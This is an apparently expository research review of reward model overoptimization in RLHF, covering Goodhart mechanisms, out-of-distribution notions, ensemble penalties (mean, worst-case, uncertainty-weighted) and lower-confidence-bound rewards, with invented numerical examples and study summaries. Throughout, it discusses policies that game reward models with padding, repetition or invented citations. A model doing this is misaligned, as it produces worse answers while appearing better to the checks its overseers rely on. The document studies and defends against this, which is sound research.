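# Whether exploited responses look out-of-distribution to the reward model

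## Reward models, overoptimization and what "out-of-distribution" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers train it on people's comparisons between responses, then use its scores to improve the language model's output, either by picking the best of several responses or by reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is only an estimate of what people would think, a search for high scores also finds responses whose scores are too high. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls, a stage researchers call overoptimization. An exploited response is one that the reward model scores well above its true quality and that optimization has favoured for that reason.

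Several proposed remedies rely on the assumption that exploited responses are unfamiliar to the reward model, or "out-of-distribution". If they were, a developer could find and penalize them without knowing the right answer. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "out-of-distribution" means, and researchers have used the phrase to mean several things.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Most reward models turn these labels into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, with r for the score:

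P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Developers usually build the network by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a small "head" that maps the model's internal representation of the prompt and response to one number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In a model like LLaMA 7B, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the head is linear and the representation stays fixed, training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists.

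Only differences between scores matter in the formula. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. So a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and two reward models can score a response differently merely because their constants differ. Comparing their scores requires fixing the constants first. The formula also gives a probability for each pair, which *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) treats as the reward model's confidence. That probability doesn't indicate how much data it is based on.

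The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n: draw n responses from a fixed language model and keep the one with the highest score. The fixed model is usually the SFT model, meaning a language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

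Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from (again usually the SFT model), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The optimal policy under this objective has π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). Exploitation follows from this form, because if the reward model overrates a response by δ, the response's probability goes up by an extra factor of e^(δ/τ). With τ at 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 makes the response about 148 times likelier than a correct score would have made it. The penalty applies to all movement from the starting model and is no stronger where the reward model is wrong.

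### The proxy and the gold score

Researchers saw overoptimization in video games before they measured it in language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an agent that learned an Atari game from a frozen reward model. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

The standard account of overoptimization in language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The OpenAI researchers needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million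 to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines the losses that eventually overtake them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although the researchers warned that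 this result might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of this setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised the peak by less than the one before. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

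An important weakness of the design for the present question is that the gold model is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues cautioned that reward models correlate substantially with each other. If the gold and proxy models both overrate a response, the experiment counts that response as good.

### Far, uncertain and wrong

A response can be far from some reference set of responses, the reward model can be uncertain about it, and the reward model can score it incorrectly. Any one of these can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse because networks tend to err on unfamiliar inputs.

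*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image classifier can give a confident answer on an input far from its training data. A network that has only learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to match the features that separate the two vehicles. Measuring distance inside the network may not catch this, because the network may never have learned the features that would set the dog apart. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used a standard distance score to detect dogs, detection scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reward model training similarly favors features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Other features that would mark a response as unfamiliar don't help with that task, though the underlying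 language model brings many of them from its own training.

A response can also be new to a reward model without being wrongly scored. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated an automated judge on answers by four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. The calibration data included none of the fifth model's answers, yet the judge's average reward never exceeded the true accuracy across 25,600 answers per run.

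Some exploited responses do look out-of-distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) presents a long, step-by-step, incorrect answer that the reward model scored at the 99.8th percentile of all responses and that the paper's detector flagged as out-of-distribution. The paper attributes the flag to the answer not following the usual format, so an equally wrong answer in that format might not have been flagged.

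### Far from what?

A response is out-of-distribution only relative to a reference distribution. The three main candidates are the responses in the preference data, the outputs of the SFT model, and the text used to pretrain the underlying language model. For example, typical preference data contain nothing like a page of legal boilerplate in reply to a question about cooking, and the SFT model would almost never write one, but the boilerplate itself would be ordinary in pretraining text from the web.

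The preference data are the natural reference distribution for explaining a reward model's mistakes, because they contain the labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the choice between these data and the policy's initial responses made little difference, because the policy had written the responses that the gold model labelled. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the two sets usually differ in practice. In their dialogue experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses in the preference data, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Even before optimization, such a policy's answers may be some distance from anything the annotators compared. A KL penalty then keeps the policy near its starting point, but not necessarily near the labelled responses.

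Best-of-n shows why the choice of reference distribution matters. Every response it returns is sampled from the SFT model, so an exploited response can be rare among that model's outputs but not outside their distribution. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the SFT model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went up to n = 12,500 in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and put the divergence there at about 8.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). The formula depends only on n, so it measures how strongly the procedure selects and would give the same value whether the winning responses were gibberish or excellent.

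*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes a shift in the prompts from a shift in the responses to the same prompts. Optimization on a fixed set of prompts produces only a response shift, so a reward model's failure on, say, medical questions it never trained on is evidence about prompt shift instead. The distribution of responses can also shift without any single response becoming unusual. If a policy starts answering every question with a tidy 400-word list, its output has changed drastically, but a detector that checks one response at a time may not flag any of them.

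### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" also has more than one meaning. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). More study won't help anyone predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may also give each answer a 50% chance, but they can find the answer in a dictionary.

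Preference data are noisy. According to Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time. When a reward model assigns a 50% probability that one response is preferred to another, it may have learned from thousands of similar pairs that people are evenly split, or it may have seen no similar pairs. Only the second case involves epistemic uncertainty, which more relevant data would reduce. Remedies for overoptimization try to detect this kind of uncertainty. A penalty that mistakenly responded to label noise would steer the policy away from responses on which people's tastes differ, without discouraging exploits.

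Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty from having too little data to find the best predictor of the chosen type, and uncertainty about whether that type can represent the truth. Several reward models of the same design, trained on the same comparisons, can disagree because there is too little data. If the design can't represent the truth, they may well all make the same errors.

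### Four places for an exploit to be

In the table below, "near" and "far" describe a response's distance from the preference data. "Confident" means there is little epistemic uncertainty, so several reward models trained on those data would give the response nearly the same score. The examples are invented, and in each one the score is too high.

| | Confident score | Uncertain score |
|---|---|---|
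| Near the data | A polished answer of normal length with a false date in it, in a style annotators usually preferred. Neither penalty catches it. | An ordinary-looking proof with a subtle gap, where few training pairs turned on such gaps. An ensemble penalty can catch it. |
| Far from the data | A 5,000-word answer where training answers had 300 words and longer ones usually won. A distance penalty can catch it. | A reply that dissolves into repeated symbols, unlike anything in the training pairs. Either penalty can catch it. |

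An ensemble penalty lowers the reward when several reward models disagree about a response, so it applies to the right-hand column. A distance penalty lowers the reward when the response's internal representation is far from those of a reference set, so it applies to the bottom row. "Can catch" is a modest claim, because the penalty still has to be larger than the overestimate, and good responses also fall in all four cells and receive the same penalties.

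A network can be confident about inputs far from its training data, as in the far-but-confident cell. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common class of image classifiers gives confidence arbitrarily close to 100% to inputs far enough out in almost any direction. The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, which excludes even real images, so for reward models it is at best a suggestive analogy. But the Bradley-Terry formula could produce a similar effect. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.5 for every extra hundred words. An otherwise equal answer that is a thousand words longer then wins by 5 points, which the formula converts into a 99.3% probability that people prefer it. If the members of an ensemble have each learned a slightly different bonus for length, their scores spread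 apart as the answer grows and the case moves into the uncertain column, but if the bonuses match, it stays where it is.

Real cases are harder to place. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that a single reward model overrated, an error the rest of the ensemble could correct. They also show a wordy, unresponsive reply that all the reward models scored as good. This second reply belongs in the confident column, but we can't tell its row from the scores alone.

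### What the location implies about the cause

The row bears on why overoptimization happens. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. One, adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent with its own goals, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for it. The other three could each explain a falling gold score.

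In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a region where the relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens it to extrapolation. The 5,000-word answer is an example: longer answers were better over the range that the annotators saw, and the reward model extended that trend beyond it. If extremal Goodhart is the main cause, exploited responses should fall outside the range of the training data, in the bottom row.

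Regressional Goodhart requires no new territory. The score equals true quality plus some error, and whoever selects the highest scores selects partly for large errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better in quality. An ensemble can detect errors caused by random differences between training runs, because those differences make the reward models disagree. It may miss errors caused by mistaken labels, because all the models share the same training data.

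In this simple model, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so they expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the decline. This was an interpretation, since scores and KL divergences cannot establish where the exploited responses lay relative to the training data, and they acknowledged that errors with some other distribution could also produce a decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough (when the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a falling gold curve does not prove extrapolation.

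In causal Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so when annotators reward the information, the reward model learns to reward length. Optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative, and it can do this entirely within the range of lengths in the training data. Because the same correlation affects every reward model trained on those comparisons, the likely result is a confident error close to the training data, which both penalties miss. "Causal" is a somewhat loose label here, because Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for cases where someone intervenes on the system, and they class a neglected common cause under pure selection as regressional or extremal. Best-of-n is pure selection, but reinforcement learning looks more like an intervention because it changes what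 the policy writes.

The appropriate remedy depends on the diagnosis. A common one is to periodically collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from β, the term they attributed to extremal Goodhart, and does not reduce the regressional losses. A reward model that has mistaken length for information needs more specific comparisons, in which the longer answer is the less informative one.

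## The case from ensembles: reward models disagree about exploited responses

Reward models trained on the same comparisons still differ, because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, leave each one with some mistakes of its own. The case from ensembles is that exploited responses mostly depend on these individual mistakes. If so, a response that scores high because of one model's mistake should get an ordinary score from the others, and the developer can detect it from the spread of scores without knowing what kind of trick it relies on.

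The argument is very strong if the reward models' errors are independent. Suppose each reward model wrongly gives high scores to a tenth of all bad responses. Out of 12,500 bad responses, about 1,250 would get a high score from any one model, so a search for high scores would easily find some. If five reward models err independently, only one bad response in 100,000 gets a high score from all five, and the same 12,500 would probably contain none. But if the five make exactly the same errors, they all give high scores to the same 1,250 responses, and using five is no better than using one.

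According to a formal result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the ensemble members' rewards are unbiased estimates of the gold reward, the gold score of a policy trained on their average approaches the best attainable score, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for k members. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best according to the biased average, however many members there are. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that training members with different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they make different errors on the responses that optimization reaches.

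### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models into a single reward:

- mean optimization: R_mean = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- worst-case optimization (WCO): R_WCO = min rᵢ
- uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R_UWO = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − R_mean)²

Averaging the members' scores only dilutes an error, so if one member out of five overrates a response by 5 points, the mean still rises by 1. WCO uses the lowest score, so the ensemble doesn't overrate a response as long as at least one member scores it correctly. UWO penalizes disagreement directly through its last term, which is the variance of the members' scores weighted by λ.

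In this invented example, the ensemble has five members and λ = 0.5. A is a sound response, B is a poor one overrated mainly by the first member, and C is a bad one overrated by all five.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | UWO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
| B | 5, 1, 2, 1.5, 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 2.998 |

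A developer with only the first reward model would pick B. The mean ranks B above A, while WCO and UWO rank it below A. C ranks first under all three methods. Raising λ doesn't help, because A and C have the same variance, so C stays exactly 1 point ahead of A. The penalty works only if the reward models tend to disagree about bad responses with high scores, as they do about B.

For responses like B, the formula limits how much a response can gain from an error in a single member. If four of the five members give the same score and the fifth overrates the response by δ, the mean goes up by 0.2δ and the penalty is 0.08δ². The net gain peaks at 0.125 points, when δ = 1.25, and past δ = 2.5 the response scores lower than it would have without the error. If all five members overrate the response by δ, its score rises by the full δ.

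The penalty can also wrongly lower a good response's reward, because variance is the same whether the odd score is too high or too low. If four members give a good response a 3 and one mistakenly gives it a 0, its UWO reward is 1.68, which is less than A's. *RewardUQ* (2026) also warns that the arbitrary constants in the members' scores can inflate the standard deviation and spoil the uncertainty estimate. In the example, if the first member scored everything 2 points higher, A's variance would rise from 0.004 to 0.644.

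### The main experiment

Coste and colleagues tested the idea with Gao and colleagues' design and openly available models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models. The proxy reward models, also built from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

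Each ensemble had five members, all trained on identical data from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples. Even with so little variation, when the researchers optimized against each 44-million-parameter reward model separately, some were overoptimized and others were not. Performance on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would be, and the reward model with the worst validation loss was among those that were not. This supports the argument's premise that at least some exploitable errors are specific to one training run.

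In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean overoptimized with noisy labels.

The researchers also trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ensembles were less effective under PPO, where WCO and UWO on their own reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which lowered the gold score considerably. With the small penalty, the ensembles remained stable even in a run of 10,000 steps.

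The need for a KL penalty counts against the view that exploits always cause disagreement. Too small a λ could explain UWO's failure but not WCO's, since WCO has no λ. If the lowest of five scores keeps rising while the gold score falls, then even the member giving the lowest score is increasingly overrating the policy's responses. So PPO apparently found some responses like C, although far fewer than it would have found against a single reward model.

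It's also worth separating what the penalty contributes from what averaging contributes. The mean makes no use of disagreement. It is simply a more accurate score, because some of the members' errors cancel out. Coste and colleagues report how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's final responses to those from a single reward model, and several of these comparisons, all with 25% label noise, cover both the mean and UWO:

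| Optimization | Size of each reward model | Win rate of mean | Win rate of UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the improvement. Under PPO, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, which is the better evidence that disagreement carries information about exploitation. The standard deviations across the five single reward models are over 3 points in the PPO rows, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

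The design also favors ensembles because the false labels were random, so they didn't push all five members toward the same wrong preference, as human annotators' fondness for long answers might. Eisenstein and colleagues made their ensembles more diverse by varying the pretraining seed, but such members still learn from the same labels.

In one sample, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The UWO policy's answer was shorter and more varied, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. This error isn't necessarily an exploit, since a 1.4-billion-parameter model gets many facts wrong even when the reward doesn't encourage it to. But five small reward models could easily all miss an error like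 that, whereas they might well disagree about how much to reward endless repetition.

### Disagreement during training

Better gold scores are indirect evidence of disagreement, but Coste and colleagues also measured it directly by tracking the variance among the scores of five 44-million-parameter reward models while PPO trained the policy.

| Labels | Variance at the start | Change when optimizing the mean | Change under UWO |
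|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Small | Rose almost threefold | Rose by a relatively small amount |
| 25% noise | Much higher | Rose about 2.5-fold | Rose by about 20% |

They set the penalty weight λ to 0.1 for the noisy UWO run, a fifth of its value in their main best-of-n results. They took the pattern as a hint that optimizing the ensemble mean exploits whichever members overrate a response, and that the penalty prevents this.

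As the argument predicts, disagreement rose under mean optimization. The policy moved toward responses on which the members disagreed more, even though that objective doesn't reward disagreement. The small rise under UWO is less informative, because UWO trains the policy to avoid variance and would keep it down even if variance had nothing to do with quality. The UWO result is still interesting because the gold score was also better.

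However, these figures are averages over all the policy's outputs at a given point in training, so they don't compare exploited responses with sound ones. A policy trained on the ensemble's mean writes better responses for a while, then worse ones, and both may differ from what it wrote at the start. If the members disagree about anything new, average disagreement rises whether or not the new responses are exploits.

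Variance among reward models can rise even when no response exploits them. Suppose three reward models rank all responses perfectly but use slightly different scales, so that a response of quality q gets scores of 0.9q, q and 1.1q. If quality goes from 1 to 3, the variance increases ninefold. A quality increase of about 73% is enough to triple it. Something like this could account for part of what Coste and colleagues saw, but average variance alone doesn't show how much. A more direct test would take responses with similar ensemble scores, sort them by gold score, and check whether the overrated ones have higher variance.

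With noisy labels, the ensemble members disagreed much more even before any optimization. A variance threshold that flags exploited responses well with one ensemble could therefore be useless with another, even if both have the same architecture and prompts.

### Ensembles of small adapters

Five full reward models take five times the memory of one, which is a serious obstacle when each has billions of parameters. Several later ensembles use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the pretrained network, which all members can share, and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. Members that share so much may also make the same errors.

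*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to that worry. They trained ensembles of five LoRA members on summaries of Reddit posts, used each ensemble to train a policy, and recorded the standard deviation of the scores as the policy moved away from the SFT model. With ordinary LoRA members, disagreement rose sharply between a KL divergence of 0 and 50, while the policy was still writing good summaries. This made it hard to distinguish responses with high gold scores from the overoptimized ones that came later, at roughly 50 to 100.

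The researchers then added a term to the training loss that encourages members to differ from each other. The term stacks one weight matrix from each member into a larger matrix and maximizes the sum of that matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm), relative to its overall size. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix has no more independent directions than a single member's matrix. With this term, disagreement increased gradually during optimization. The smaller of their two base models was 69.7% accurate on held-out comparisons both with and without the term, so test accuracy did not predict that the two ensembles would behave differently under optimization.

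The policy still overoptimized when Zhai and colleagues trained it on the diverse ensemble's mean, but subtracting the uncertainty estimate eliminated the problem. They suggest that the penalty discourages unusual outputs, good or bad, and they list excessive caution about some high-quality outputs as a limitation. Like Coste and colleagues, they measured how average disagreement changes during training, not which responses the reward models disagree about most.

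*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a direct test. The researchers saved responses every 10 steps of PPO and compared the ensemble's disagreement with the gap between the proxy and gold scores, which is the size of the reward model's error. On the summarization data, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with this gap, and using five models didn't fix the problem. The researchers suspected that the 3-billion-parameter models had not captured the preferences well.

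Another possible explanation is that the three small reward models agreed because they all correctly scored the exploited responses low. The policy was optimizing a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, so it was not being trained to exploit the small ones. Their disagreement could therefore stay low even when the large model's score was badly wrong. Comparing the large model's scores with theirs could still have revealed the error. The result is evidence against using a separate ensemble's internal spread as a monitor, but weaker evidence about ensembles whose own scores are being optimized.

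### Disagreement about unfamiliar responses

Disagreement is usually expected to work because it measures epistemic uncertainty, but the evidence that it does so in reward models is mixed. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained an ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter reward models and compared its average disagreement on ordinary chat with its disagreement on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Disagreement was about the same on all of them. This shows that an ensemble may not disagree more on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but not that it would miss exploited responses, which the test didn't include.

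Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, tying each to the starting model with a different strength, and then optimized each against the mean of three reward models. The most tightly tied version wrote the responses closest to the center of the reward models' training data, as measured inside one of the reward models, and the ensemble disagreed most about those responses. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 for the three versions, ordered from farthest from the data to closest.

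That result comes from only three settings, and three numbers would fall in a predicted order one time in six by chance. Between the last two settings, disagreement hardly changed while the paper's measure of damage more than tripled, from 43.0 to 145.8. The paper also interprets a mostly negative gap between proxy and true reward as overestimation by the proxy, but under its own definition a negative gap means underestimation. If the result held up, it would be a good example of uncertain scores near the training data, and a reason not to treat distance and disagreement as the same signal.

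### Gains that don't depend on disagreement

In some later work, ensembles help even when nothing penalizes disagreement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built three-member ensembles from LoRA adapters and from separate output layers on a shared network. GPT-4 judged the responses obtained with both kinds to be better than those obtained with a single reward model. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone. Their best-of-n tests stopped at n = 200, which may be too little optimization for the penalty to matter.

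Sun and colleagues optimized for longer, training a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO on their five-member ensemble. GPT-4o mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. With a single reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. The mean, WCO and UWO all delayed the peak to step 896, with maximum win rates of 47.0%, 50.3% and 47.8%. The delay is a benefit of ensembling, but WCO and UWO delayed the peak no longer than the mean did, and UWO's maximum win rate was below that of a single reward model.

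An ensemble can help even when its members share nearly all their parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), PPO against three linear scoring heads on one shared network reached gold scores similar to those from PPO against three complete reward models. But all three heads read the same representation, so none could penalize a flaw in a response that the network failed to represent.

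The most recent designs merge the members into one network. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", trained them on preference data, and then averaged their parameters, with weights, to get a reward model of normal size. Under PPO, the versions that had used four or six specialized experts at a time generally achieved higher gold scores than four-member ensembles that combined scores using the mean, WCO or UWO. Their gold scores still declined after a peak, but stayed well above those of an ordinary reward model. A merged model gives only one score per response, so there is no disagreement between members to penalize, and something else must have made it harder to exploit.

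Averaging has limits even when the ensemble members are much more varied than five seeds of one model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using the average verdict of four language models from different families, one of which was the model in training. Accuracy improved at first but fell with extended training, while the average verdict kept improving. The researchers did not subtract a disagreement penalty, so we don't know whether the four evaluators disagreed about the wrong answers, as the case from ensembles would predict, or had all come to accept them.

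## The case from lower-confidence-bound rewards: uncertainty estimated within one reward model

A single reward model can also provide an estimate of its uncertainty. Developers usually use this estimate to compute a lower-confidence-bound reward, the lowest reward that the preference data leave plausible, and train the policy on that instead of the score. The bound is close to the score where the data are plentiful but well below it where they are sparse, because the score could be very wrong there. Training therefore favors responses in sparse regions less than it would if it used the score.

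The same calculation is common in bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In those problems, designers often add the uncertainty as a bonus, because trying a little-known option reveals its payoff. When a policy trains against a frozen reward model, the uncertainty is a penalty instead, because nobody labels the policy's responses during training, so trying an unfamiliar kind of response reveals nothing about its true quality.

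The penalty works as intended only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for exploited responses than for sound responses with similar scores. A better final policy is only weak evidence of this, because almost any constraint on the policy can delay overoptimization.

### Deriving the penalty

Let e be the list of numbers (features) with which a reward model represents a prompt and response, and ŵ the head's learned weights, so that a linear head gives the score ŵᵀe. Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 built adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) on this structure, argue that the features come from pretraining on vast amounts of text and generalize well, whereas the weights depend entirely on the preference data. On this view, the uncertainty that matters is about the weights. The penalty follows in four steps:

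1. Summarize the training data in a matrix M = cI + Σ e eᵀ, where the sum runs over every response in the preference data and c is a small constant that keeps M invertible. M is essentially an uncentered covariance matrix, and it is large in directions of feature space that the data covered often.
2. Bound the weights. With probability 1 − δ, the best weights w* satisfy (w* − ŵ)ᵀ M (w* − ŵ) ≤ b², where a smaller δ requires a larger b. This region is an ellipsoid around ŵ, thin in well-covered directions and long in the others.
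3. Convert the bound on the weights into a bound on the score. The score's error is eᵀ(w* − ŵ), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most b√(eᵀM⁻¹e).
4. Subtract that amount from the score: r_LCB = ŵᵀe − b√(eᵀM⁻¹e).

The developer computes M⁻¹ once. After that, the penalty for a response with 4,096 features takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the reward model.

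This invented example has two features, how detailed an answer looks and how heavily it cites sources. Of the 102 comparisons in the data, 99 pair an answer that has detail at strength 1 with an answer that has neither feature. The other 3 pair an answer that has citations at strength 1 with an answer that has neither. With c = 1, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both learned weights are 1, and b = 1.

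| Response | Detail, citations | Score | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a sound, detailed answer | 3, 0 | 3 | √(9/100) = 0.30 | 2.70 |
| B: a thin answer with invented citations | 1, 3 | 4 | √(1/100 + 9/4) = 1.50 | 2.50 |
| C: padding that looks like detail | 5, 0 | 5 | √(25/100) = 0.50 | 4.50 |

B scores higher than A before the penalty, but most of its score comes from a weight estimated from three comparisons, and the penalty puts it below A. With 99 comparisons about citations instead of 3, B's penalty would shrink to 0.32 and B would again score higher than A, even though its citations are invented. C scores highest in each of these cases, because plenty of data supports rewarding detail and the reward model doesn't distinguish padding from detail. C drops below A only if b exceeds 10, and at that point an empty answer, with both features at zero, scores higher than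 either.

### What the penalty measures

M doesn't contain the labels, so for given features the penalty would be the same whether annotators had agreed on every comparison or chosen at random. It depends only on how a response compares with the training responses, which makes it a distance penalty, closely related to the Mahalanobis distance that some methods compute in a compressed representation.

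A more technical problem is that Zhang and colleagues build M from individual responses, whereas comparisons determine the weights only through the differences between paired responses, as Liu and colleagues explain. If both answers in each of the 99 comparisons above had been equally detailed, the comparisons would contain no information about how much detail is worth. Yet the first entry of M would rise to 199 and A's penalty would fall to 0.21. Building M from the differences would give A a penalty of 3. Real pairs seldom match so exactly, but responses written by the same language model share many features.

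The proof also assumes an infinitely wide network, under which the true reward is a linear function of the features plus a remainder no larger than some constant. Zhang and colleagues drop this constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them, but the remainder itself can vary between responses. If no feature separates padding from detail, C's overestimate is part of the remainder, which the penalty does not cover.

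### Uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. To provoke severe overoptimization, they flipped 30% of the proxy's training labels and removed the KL penalty.

On both datasets, the feature-based uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, including on the summarization data, where disagreement among the three smaller reward models had not tracked the gap. This is evidence that uncertainty and overestimation grow together during PPO. But like the ensemble studies' averages, this comparison follows the policy over time, so it doesn't show that the overrated responses at a given step were the uncertain ones.

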